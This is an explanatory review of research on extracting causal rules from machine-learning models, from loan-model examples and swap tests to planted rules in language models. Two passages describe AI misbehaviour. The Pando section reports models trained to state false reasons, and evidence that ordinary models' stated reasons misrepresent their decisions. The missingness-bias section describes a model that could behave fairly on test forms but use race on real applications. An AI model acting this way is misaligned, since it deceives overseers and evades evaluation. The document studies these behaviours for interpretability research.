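The researchers trained ordinary networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either changing its colour or swapping it for a digit of the other size. The networks' predictions differed from the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits. Colour-based labels differ from shape-based labels about equally often, so the researchers conclude that the networks had learned the colour rule.

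Increasing the number of images from 300 to 60,000 did not change this. But when one digit in ten had a random colour, the disagreement fell from 28% with 100 images to 3% with 60,000.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that the problem affects every method that relies on ordinary data. Suppose two rules fit all such data but give different outputs on a share d of the possible edits. The method receives the same data whichever rule is true, so it gives the same answer in both cases. That answer must be wrong on at least d/2 of the edits for one of the two rules.

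### Choosing edits that separate the candidates

Their own method, Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), looks for edits on which the possible explanations disagree:

1. List the candidate causal models that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find the cheapest edit for which two candidates predict different outputs.
3. Make that edit, run the real model, and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong output.
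4. Repeat until no edit within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true mechanism was on the original list, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the model's output for every permitted edit within the limit, including untested edits.

For example, suppose all the bank's high earners lived in the postcode and nobody else did. The rules "high income and low debt" and "postcode and low debt" would then both fit every past decision. If we take an approved applicant's form and change the postcode entry to "no", the first rule predicts approval and the second predicts refusal, so we can choose between them with a single query.

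In a simpler version of the digit task, with only pure red and pure green ink, a network might judge each of the three digits by its shape, its colour, both together or either one. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates. Each edit gives a yes/no answer, which can at best halve the list, so no method can guarantee to finish in fewer than six edits. ISS never needed more than six to determine the results of all edits that change up to two things.

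With a continuous range of colours, ISS needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, out of about 210 permitted. Whenever the true mechanism was among the candidates, its final predictions were within 0.05 of the network's output probability on every permitted edit.

However, the researchers drew up the candidates using recordings of units inside the networks, which had a separate unit for each digit. Someone with access only to inputs and outputs would probably have to start with a longer list.

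### When the true mechanism is not on the list

Suppose the bank's model approves only people with a high income, low debt and the postcode. Changing the postcode entry to "no" then produces a refusal, which leaves "postcode and low debt" as the only candidate, and ISS stops. But this candidate wrongly predicts that the model would approve someone with the postcode, low debt and a modest income. ISS never tries that form, because it only tries forms for which the remaining candidates make different predictions.

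Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks with this kind of problem. Every candidate assumed that a certain internal unit carried the network's reading of the pointer, but the unit had no effect on the output. When ISS used only image edits, it predicted these networks' outputs correctly. When it could also overwrite the unit, 97% of its runs at the higher of two cost limits ended with a false guarantee. Checking up to 20 more randomly chosen edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

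The researchers also give a formula for how many random checks are enough. If the remaining candidates are wrong about a share ρ of the permitted edits, the number of checks needed to discover this with probability 1 − β is about

ln(1/β) / ρ

If a candidate rule is wrong about 5% of edits, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding an error, and about 60 checks have a 95% chance. Random checks are good at exposing rules that are often wrong, but a rule with rare exceptions can easily pass them.

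### Edits that produce unrealistic inputs

A small red digit never appears in the training images, but it is still a clear picture of a digit. Other edits produce inputs unlike anything real. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its output to "healthy" when other parts of the scan are blacked out, although the tumour is still visible.

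In this experiment, the diagnosis probably changed because the classifier was never trained on scans with black squares, and such scans push its output towards one class. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the healthy tissue was necessary for the diagnosis. Sridhar and colleagues call this push towards one class missingness bias. They measure it by how much the overall mix of predicted classes shifts when they mask parts of the inputs at random.

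The rule "if these patches are black, the output is 'healthy'" is true of the model, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which parts of real scans matter. We could use more realistic replacements, but the answer depends on which we choose, just as the precision of the rule "postcode and low debt" depended on where the other entries came from. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains that filling in values from everyone can create unrealistic combinations, while filling in values that fit the other inputs changes the question.

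Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's outputs instead of the edits to its inputs. They fit a linear adjustment to the classifier's raw scores so that its predictions for masked inputs match its predictions for the originals as closely as possible. With two classes, the adjustment has six parameters, and fitting it requires no access to the model's internals. On brain scans, it improved the explanations from both LIME and SHAP, as judged by whether the top-ranked parts of a scan were enough to maintain the model's confidence.

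This takes little compute and is useful for importance scores, but it is less suitable for causal rules. A rule extracted this way describes the classifier together with the adjustment, but the hospital uses the classifier alone. The adjustment is also fitted to preserve the original prediction when the mask covers the tumour, even though the output should change in that case.

Sridhar and colleagues note that dishonest developers can also exploit unrealistic inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. For instance, a model that recognises artificial test forms could ignore race on those and use it on real applications.

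### How hard it is to find the shortest rule

Even with a complete description of the model, it can take too much computation to find a short rule that holds for every input. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out the difficulty of four tasks for models with yes/no inputs:

| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
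|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given rule always holds | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the shortest rule that always holds | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that meet given conditions and get a positive output | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No method is fast for all cases of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

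Rules are easy to find for linear models because each input affects the score separately. To find the shortest rule, we calculate how far each input could move the score toward the opposite output if it took its worst value. We then fix the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that could move the score furthest, until the rest together cannot reverse the output.

Finding the shortest rule that explains a decision tree's prediction is NP-complete, which is surprising because people often treat decision trees as self-explanatory. The path from the top of the tree to the prediction always gives a valid rule, but that rule may contain unnecessary conditions. For neural networks, even checking a proposed rule is hard, because a single exception anywhere in the input space would disprove it.

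Allowing rules to have some exceptions does not remove the difficulty. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that adding a true condition can make such a rule less reliable. For example, the bank's model refuses 60% of all applicants, 20% of those with a high income, and 100% of those with both a high income and heavy debt. In a rule explaining why an applicant with both was refused, adding "high income" first lowers the reliability from 60% to 20%. A search that adds or removes one condition at a time can therefore stop at a poor rule.

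Bassan and colleagues prove that, for neural networks and tree ensembles, no fast method can always find a rule for a single prediction whose length is within any fixed multiple of the shortest possible, unless P = NP. This holds even if the rule has to be tested against only one recorded case.

They also show that it is much easier to answer a related question about the whole model, namely which inputs usually determine the output once they are fixed. For this question, fixing another input never makes the answer less reliable on average, so a method that starts with all the inputs and repeatedly drops the least useful one will reach a set from which nothing more can be removed. This is fast for any model that runs quickly, provided reliability is measured on a fixed dataset. However, the result for the bank would be just "income and debt", which is less informative than a causal rule because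 it doesn't give the values that lead to approval.

### How many queries a guaranteed rule takes

Barceló and colleagues' results assume that the whole model is available to read. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, instead count the queries needed when only the outputs are visible. Suppose a model has n yes/no inputs, and for every prediction there is some rule with at most k conditions that guarantees it. Ignoring constant factors, finding such a rule takes:

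| What the outsider can do | Queries or examples that are enough | Minimum needed |
|---|---|---|
| Query any model | 2ᵏ × k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |
| Query a monotone model | n, or k⁸ log n | k log n |
| See random examples from a monotone model | 2ᵏ × k log n | 2ᵏ + k log n |

In a monotone model, changing an input from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal.

The 2ᵏ arises because any exception to a proposed rule has its own guaranteeing rule with at most k conditions, so at least one in 2ᵏ of the inputs that the proposed rule covers must also be exceptions. With k = 10, this is one in 1,024, and a few thousand random queries will probably find an exception. With k = 30, it is about one in a billion.

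Monotone models avoid this because the worst case is known in advance. For example, the model with 20 inputs approves anyone with at least ten yeses. For an applicant with 12, a method by the computer scientist Dana Angluin changes each "yes" to "no" in turn and keeps the change if the model still approves. The first two changes leave ten yeses, and the model still approves. Each later change causes a refusal, so the method reverses it. After 12 queries, the ten remaining yeses form a guaranteed rule, because the model approves even when all the other inputs are "no", which is the worst case.

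Blanc and colleagues' algorithm for monotone models needs about k⁸ log n queries, a large improvement when n is enormous and k is small. But if k is 10, k⁸ is 100 million, so Angluin's method would need fewer queries for most models. Many models are also not monotone, such as a lender's model that accepts an income of £45,000 but rejects £50,000.

Choosing the queries matters because someone who sees only random cases needs at least about 2ᵏ of them, even for a monotone model (last row of the table).

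*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) gives a more encouraging result for rules that allow a few exceptions. If a model typically has short rules of this kind, the paper's algorithm finds one for most inputs using a manageable number of queries. However, "most" and "few" are measured over inputs in which every entry is an independent coin flip. Real applicants' data does not follow this distribution, so a rule with few exceptions by this measure could have many at an actual bank.

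All the hardness results concern worst cases, and particular problems may be much easier. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any edit within a given cost separates two candidates is NP-complete, even if each variable has at most two direct causes. Yet on the digit images, ISS finished in 0.3 seconds on average. The problem can also be solved quickly in general if an edit can change only a few variables.

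### Rules about pixels and rules about objects

A short rule can still be useless if nobody understands its conditions. Most people can't interpret "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" or a condition on one of the 1,280 numbers in a heart trace. People think of images in terms of objects and parts, but a model that takes pixels has no "beak" input to change.

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, change objects by editing the picture. Their system uses one AI model to name the things in an image, a second to find the region each one occupies, and a third to erase that region and fill in a plausible background. It then runs the classifier on the edited picture. The score for a concept k is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction:

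score(k) = confidence in the original image − confidence with k removed

The researchers compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that requires access to a network's internals, on images labelled with objects, parts and materials. For ResNet50, a widely used network, removing the concepts OCCAM identified lowered confidence by an average of 47%, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. Removing only the concept with the largest effect in each image lowered confidence by 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82% for CE-FAM.

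Larger drops are weak evidence of better explanations, because erasing more of a picture tends to reduce confidence more, and these averages were not adjusted for the size of the erased region. In OCCAM's summary for the class "macaw", the concepts with the largest effects included "macaw", "parrot" and "plumage", while "beak" and "eye" had little effect. The large effect of "macaw" is unsurprising, since erasing it removes the object being classified.

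A concept's name can also suggest more than the edit tests. For one classifier, OCCAM listed "youth" among the main concepts behind the prediction "volleyball". OCCAM can remove youth from a photograph only by erasing the region that shows a young person, so this test cannot show whether the person's age mattered.

To check that the edits looked realistic, the researchers used a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. The original and edited images differed very little, so the researchers concluded that visual flaws had not caused the drops in confidence. These edits are better than black squares, but the measure compares whole sets, so it could miss a minority of strange edits.

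OCCAM's scores have a causal basis but are not causal rules. OCCAM calculates them by removing one concept at a time, so it can miss two concepts when either alone is enough for the prediction. Establishing a rule such as "if there is a beak and red plumage, the classifier predicts a macaw" would require adding both features to other pictures and checking the output.

### Rules that match the behaviour but not the mechanism

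Another approach is to record what a model does and fit a causal surrogate to the records. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) did this for AI agents trained to play games. In one strategy game, experts chose variables such as the number of barracks or soldiers on each side. The researchers replayed games and estimated how a change in each variable affected each of the others, holding the rest fixed. They drew an arrow from one variable to another if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects were in the same direction.

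To test whether such graphs matched the agents' behaviour, they used them to predict the agents' actions in four games. They compared the results with those of an ordinary decision tree, which makes no causal assumptions:

| Game | Causal graph | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| LunarLander | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 86.0% | 80.3% |

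The causal graphs did better in three of the four games, but accurate predictions do not show that the arrows are right. The decision tree has no causal arrows and was nearly as accurate in most games. The test also covered only moments when the graph gave a cause for the action.

The arrows came from recorded games rather than experiments on the agent, so they depend on the assumption that the chosen variables include every relevant confounder. Some arrows may describe the game instead of the agent. For example, one runs from the number of barracks to the number of light soldiers, but barracks produce light soldiers no matter who is playing.

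Zhang and colleagues call the graphs surrogates for the agent's behaviour over the recorded games and do not claim to have recovered its internal reasoning. The coloured digits show why the restriction to recorded games matters, because a colour rule and a shape rule can agree on every recorded image but disagree on an edited one.

A rule that matches a model's output on every possible input may still not describe how the model works. Suppose one bank checks an applicant's income first and checks debt only if the applicant passes, while another checks debt first and then income. Both banks approve the same people, so they cannot be distinguished by querying their decisions. But if an applicant would fail both checks, the first bank refuses because of income and the second because of debt. Finding the actual reason requires looking at the steps between the application and the decision.

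## Whether causal structure can be read from inside a neural network

Someone with access to a neural network's internals can examine the steps between its input and its output. A network consists of units, each holding a number that an equation computes from the numbers in earlier units. Researchers can read the number in any unit. They can also intervene by replacing it with a different number and letting the rest of the network run as usual.

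Neural networks are easier to study than brains or economies because researchers can measure and change every part of a network with perfect accuracy, a point Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make in *Causal Abstraction*. In one sense researchers already know all the causal facts, since the network's equations and weights are a complete causal model of how it produces its outputs. But even a small language model such as Gemma 2 2B has about two billion weights, and nobody can learn much by reading them. Karimi describes this causal knowledge as exact but beyond human comprehension at that scale.

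Too much detail can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, "the bank approved because unit 5 was at 0.73" suggests that the bank would have refused at 0.72.

### Testing a simple model by swapping internal values

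A causal abstraction is a simple causal model whose variables and interventions correspond to those of a more detailed one. To test whether a simple model is an abstraction of a network, researchers take these steps:

1. Propose a simple causal model with a few understandable variables.
2. Match each internal variable to a part of the network.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Copy the matched part's value from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
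4. Make the same swap in the simple model and check whether it gives the same output.

They repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps on which the two outputs agree is the "interchange intervention accuracy", or swap accuracy for short.

For the loan rule, take a simple model with one internal variable, "qualified", which is 1 if the applicant has a high income and low debt:

qualified = high income × low debt

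approve = qualified

Suppose the bank uses a small network, which we can call the combined network:

unit 1 = max(0, high income + low debt − 1)

unit 2 = postcode

approve if unit 1 > 0.4

We match "qualified" to unit 1. The base is a refused applicant with a high income and heavy debt, so unit 1 is 0. The source is an approved applicant, for whom it is 1. Copying the 1 into the base run changes the refusal to an approval, as the simple model predicts. The eight possible forms give 64 ordered pairs of base and source, and the network's output matches the simple model's for all of them.

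If we match "qualified" to unit 2 instead, swapping never changes the decision. The outputs still agree for 40 of the 64 pairs, or 62.5%, because most forms lead to a refusal anyway. So a swap accuracy well above zero is not evidence of a match until we know what a wrong match would score.

Now take another network that makes the same decisions, the separate network:

unit 1 = high income

unit 2 = low debt

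approve if unit 1 + unit 2 > 1.5

A simple model with separate variables for income and debt fits this network. If we copy the income unit's value from an applicant with a high income and heavy debt into the run for an applicant with a modest income and low debt, the network approves, as the model predicts. In the combined network, unit 1 is 0 for both applicants, so copying its value changes nothing and the model's prediction is wrong. Swapping internal values can therefore distinguish networks that give the same output for every possible form.

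The model with the single variable "qualified" also fits the separate network if we match the variable to both units together. A perfect score therefore shows that the simple model is correct at its own level of detail, but not that the network has a dedicated unit for the combination.

### When the information is spread over several units

Trained networks often mix several pieces of information in the same units. Suppose one unit holds "qualified + postcode" and another holds "qualified − postcode". Half their sum equals "qualified", and half their difference equals "postcode". To swap only "qualified", we can convert the two numbers into the half-sum and half-difference, swap the half-sum, and convert back. Apart from a change of scale, the conversion rotates the axes we use to describe the two units. Distributed alignment search starts with a proposed simple model and uses training to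 find a rotation under which swaps have the effects the simple model predicts.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the basic test on a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. They built a network by hand to follow this algorithm and checked every relevant swap. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and therefore 6,561 base and source pairs for each comparison. Swapping both comparisons from different sources adds 531,441 cases. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

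The algorithm is harder to find in a network that learns the task from examples. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount that researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of units in a trained network, but could do so after rotating the values in a hidden layer. The algorithm was present, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the units one by one.

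Geiger and colleagues argue that tests like these protect researchers from "just-so" stories about how a network works. A surrogate such as LIME depends only on inputs and outputs, so it gives the same explanation for the combined and separate loan networks. A simple model that passes the swap test also correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the intermediate steps. The fit can be imperfect, and researchers can decide how much error to accept for a given purpose.

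### One behaviour, many circuits

This argument is strongest if only one simple model passes the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether only one does, using networks small enough to try nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR ("exactly one of A and B"). A network can do this in several ways, such as by combining "A or B" with "both A and B", or by combining "A without B" with "B without A".

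The researchers tried two strategies. In one, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right outputs after the rest is removed, and then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 536 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 in total. In the other, they proposed two algorithms and searched for parts of the network that passed the swap test. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

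Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, since the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

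Some of this variety may be harmless. Several circuits in a network can each be enough for its output, just as a modest income and heavy debt can each be enough for a refusal. The mistake is to call any one of those circuits *the* circuit. Two different algorithms that both pass the swap test are harder to consider harmless. Still, XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of logic gates a network was trained to compute at once from one to four, the number of explanations fell.

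Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works reliably. But an applicant who wants the actual reason for a refusal needs to know which intermediate steps took place, and these can differ between rival algorithms. Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring researchers to account for the whole network and to show that the parts they leave out have no effect.

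### A matching that can fit anything

Rotations are only one way to match a simple model to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible transformation of the units. They prove that some transformation then gives a perfect swap accuracy for any algorithm that solves the task. The main conditions are that:

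- the network solves the task;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every output can be produced by some setting of each layer;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

A layer that keeps all inputs distinct contains enough information to identify them. A flexible enough transformation can recover both inputs from the hidden values, calculate what the algorithm would output after the swap, and insert hidden values that produce that output. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

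Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice as well. In one of their sentences, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the language model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's only internal variable is the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the transformation, swap accuracy reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights. On the task with pairs of shapes, it was over 80% for an untrained network.

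A natural reply is to allow only simple transformations, such as rotations. In the largest language model tested, which had 410 million parameters, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly as the model itself learned the task. Another reason to favour rotations is that later layers can easily read information stored along a straight line. But some small networks store information in ways that no rotation reveals. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which transformations we allow, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between a simple transformation and a more accurate one.

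Testing on new cases is another safeguard. Swap accuracy was low on sentences with names the researchers had not used when fitting the transformation, a problem that new sentences with familiar names had not revealed. The choice of test cases matters more than their number, as it did with the coloured digits, where a rule about colour fitted every ordinary image.

### Simple matchings can mislead too

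Restricting researchers to simple transformations does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a matching can join two unrelated parts of a network and make one appear to control the other.

The combined loan network can show how. Its decision depends only on unit 1, and nothing reads unit 2, which holds the postcode. Suppose we choose the sum of the two units as our variable and keep their difference fixed during a swap. Take two refused applicants:

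| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, without the postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| Source, with the postcode | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| Base after the swap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | approve |

These applicants' hidden values differ only in the postcode, yet copying the sum leads to an approval. Our choice of variable changed unit 1, which the postcode never affects in normal use, so the postcode only appears to have caused the approval.

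The researchers found such "parasite features" in real language models. In one experiment, they tested a deliberately nonsensical rule that the verb should be singular after "the man next to the counter" and plural after "the woman next to the counter". When the matching was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the supposed variable shifted the model's predictions between "is" and "are" as the rule required.

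Their other experiment tested a plausible rule, that a model adding two-digit numbers uses an internal variable for carrying the one. If it does, then taking this variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and inserting it into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a matching in Llama 3.1 8B that produced this kind of change. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly needed the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

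A rotation alone could not produce the carry effect, which supports keeping the matching simple. However, the researchers prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. They suggest checking whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. The two directions were at right angles for the carry variable and the nonsensical rule, but could be aligned for a genuine rule, subject-verb agreement in number. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of the network.

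### Recovering rules planted in language models

These disputes are hard to settle when nobody knows a network's true rule. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore planted known rules in 720 language models. Each was a copy of Gemma 2 2B trained to answer yes-or-no questions about cases with ten named fields, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. Each model's rule was a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only models that followed their planted rule at least 95% of the time.

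They then gave another language model, GPT-5.1, ten random cases with the planted model's answers and asked it to infer the rule. In some runs, they also gave it the output of a tool that examines the planted model's internals. GPT-4.1 applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases, and the researchers counted how often its answers matched the planted model's.

The best tool was relevance patching, which uses gradients to score how much each field contributed to the decision. The table gives results for models that had not been trained to explain themselves. "Right fields" is the F1 score for naming the fields in the true rule, which penalises both missing and extra fields.

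| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, ten cases only | Accuracy, with relevance scores | Right fields, ten cases only | Right fields, with relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

Rules with one or two fields were mostly recoverable. With four fields, predictions were hardly better than always guessing the more common answer, which would be right 50% to 60% of the time. The scores helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers, because a tree with four fields has 15 branching points and the scores do not give the threshold at each one.

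Simpler gradient scores also helped, but the other internal tools gave no reliable improvement over the ten cases alone. These included circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal values into understandable features. Zhong and colleagues examined the car-buying models to find out why. For relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for more than half of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate values into words, it accounted for about 2%, while the identity of the field accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly showed which field the model was processing, whether or not the model used that field in its decision.

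In this test, the most useful internal evidence for recovering a rule was a set of importance scores, which suggested which conditions belonged in the rule. Knowing the form of the rule also helped. A simple program that assumed the rule was a decision tree averaged 77.1% without internal access, better than GPT-5.1 with the ten cases alone (75.0%) and close to GPT-5.1 with simple gradient scores (77.9%).

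The ten cases were random, so *Pando* does not compare internal access with well-chosen queries. Changing the fields of one case one at a time would take only about ten queries and could reveal several of the fields that matter. Zhong and colleagues name such adaptive questioning as a next step. They also tested none of the matching methods that rely on swaps, so their results provide little evidence about causal abstraction itself. The setting was also easy because every field had a name and the rules used at most four of them, whereas rules that nobody planted in a model may depend on conditions without names.

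### Whether a model's stated reasons match its rule

A seemingly simpler way to find a language model's rule is to ask the model for it. Zhong and colleagues trained some of their models to give true reasons after each answer, and others to give false reasons that cited only fields unrelated to the real rule. To get a reason, they started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let the model continue.

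| Training in explanations | Ten cases only | With stated reasons | With relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| True reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

These accuracies are averaged over rules of all four sizes. True reasons improved accuracy slightly more than the best internal tool did, and false ones lowered it on balance. The internal scores helped about equally in all three conditions, so their main advantage is that they still work when the stated reasons are wrong.

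Almost a fifth of the predictions were wrong even when the reasons given were true. One likely cause is that each reason, though accurate, covered only the part of the rule that applied to that case. A tree with four fields has 16 paths, so ten cases cannot cover them all.

The experiment shows that a model can reliably follow one rule while giving fluent reasons that describe another, but not how often this happens without such training. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary language models also give reasons that do not reflect what produced their answers, and therefore consider tools for examining a model's internals worth developing.

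### Measuring the effect of a concept

Many text classifiers have no named fields, and a person would rather know how a concept such as poor service affected the output than how a particular word or unit did. Abraham and colleagues built *CEBaB* (2022) to measure such effects on classifiers that judge the overall sentiment of a review. Human writers edited reviews to change one aspect, and several annotators checked the labels. For instance, a writer could take a review that praises both the food and the service and make it complain about the service. The effect of the change on a classifier is then

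effect = output for the edited review − output for the original

This is an intervention on the text, so its measured effect can be used to judge explanation methods. An importance method or an internal tool passes if its estimate is close to that effect.

Most of the methods did poorly. The best overall was a naive baseline that approximated the edited review by sampling. INLP, which removes information about a concept from a network's internal values, was one of only two other methods to come first on any measure. Abraham and colleagues call the results "starkly negative". The results cover methods from 2022 and a single task, but they are a reason not to assume that a method finds causes just because it has access to a network's internals.

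Human edits are expensive, and writers may change more than they intend to. *LIBERTy* (2026) replaces these edits with a structural causal model of how each text is produced. Researchers can set a concept in this model, keep the outside factors fixed, and generate the text that would have resulted. Any concepts it affects change too. The effect that a method has to recover then follows from known equations instead of a writer's judgement. However, a method that does well on generated texts could still fail on real ones whose concepts are connected differently.

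## Whether people learn more from causal rules

One explanation can contain more information than another and still teach people less. For example, the approved loan applicant's Shapley values could identify the bank's whole model, but few people could work out the model from them. Researchers can test what people learn by showing different explanations to different groups and then asking everyone the same questions. Such tests are uncommon. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

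### Learning from "because" and learning from "if"

Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full. Participants first judged 40 cases. After each answer they saw the app's verdict, along with one of three kinds of text:

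- Counterfactual: with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit.
- Causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- Control: John is over the limit.

They then predicted the app's verdicts on 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. Half the cases were over the limit, so someone who always answered "over" would have scored 50%. In the table, accuracy covers both sets of cases, and the satisfaction and trust scores can range from 8 to 40.

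| Text | People | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the difference was only about two correct answers in 40. The causal group's accuracy fell between theirs and did not differ significantly from either. The causal group gave significantly lower ratings for satisfaction and trust than the counterfactual group. Its ratings were also lower than those of the control group, which got no explanation, although that difference could be due to chance.

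We can learn little about causal rules from this, because the causal sentences were not rules. Drinking 4 units doesn't guarantee that someone is over the limit, since a heavier person might be under it. The causal sentence also repeated a number participants could already see, whereas the counterfactual gave the verdict for a second case. Warren and colleagues suggest that this lack of new information explains the low ratings.

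None of the groups saw a real rule, which would have given participants much more information. For example, one practice case was a 64 kg woman who was over the limit after drinking 4 units in 90 minutes on a full stomach. More alcohol, a lower weight, less time and an empty stomach all raise the blood alcohol level, so any woman who weighs at most 64 kg and drinks at least 4 units within 90 minutes is over the limit.

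In all three groups, accuracy improved from the first set of cases to the second for gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not for the three numerical inputs. People apparently found it hard to work out thresholds from individual cases, and a rule can state a threshold directly.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the same two kinds of sentence in four experiments, using the alcohol app and an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new ones. They rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but predicted no more accurately after counterfactuals than after causal sentences. In the second experiment, people made their own decisions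 instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal sentences did.

Celar and Byrne think a counterfactual is richer because it makes people imagine two possibilities from the start, what happened and what could have happened. This might explain why people made better decisions, but it doesn't explain why their predictions did not also improve.

Prior knowledge also affected how well people did. They did better with alcohol than with chemicals when the app was right, but worse when it was wrong, presumably because its wrong predictions conflicted with what they already believed.

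### Using a set of rules and learning one

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, did test general rules. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The rules stayed on the screen while participants answered three kinds of question:

- What would the system recommend?
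- Does this recommendation fit the rules?
- If one fact about the alien changed, would that affect whether the recommendation fits?

More complicated rules slowed people down but had no clear effect on their accuracy. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra concept about six. People also took longer to use rules that defined a concept separately than rules that spelled out its conditions wherever they applied. In the loan example, defining "qualified" as "high income and low debt" could make a set of rules slower to use, even though it shortens them.

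In all six experiments, people answered the what-if questions less accurately than the prediction questions, with the odds of a correct answer between about 30% and 80% lower. They also took 9 to 21 seconds longer. This is partly because a what-if question requires applying the rules twice. But people had all the necessary information in front of them, and what-if questions are where causal rules are supposed to have an advantage.

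These results come from only 367 of the 900 recruits, because the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions or took more than five minutes over one answer. Every participant saw rules, so the experiments cannot show whether scores or counterfactuals would have worked better.

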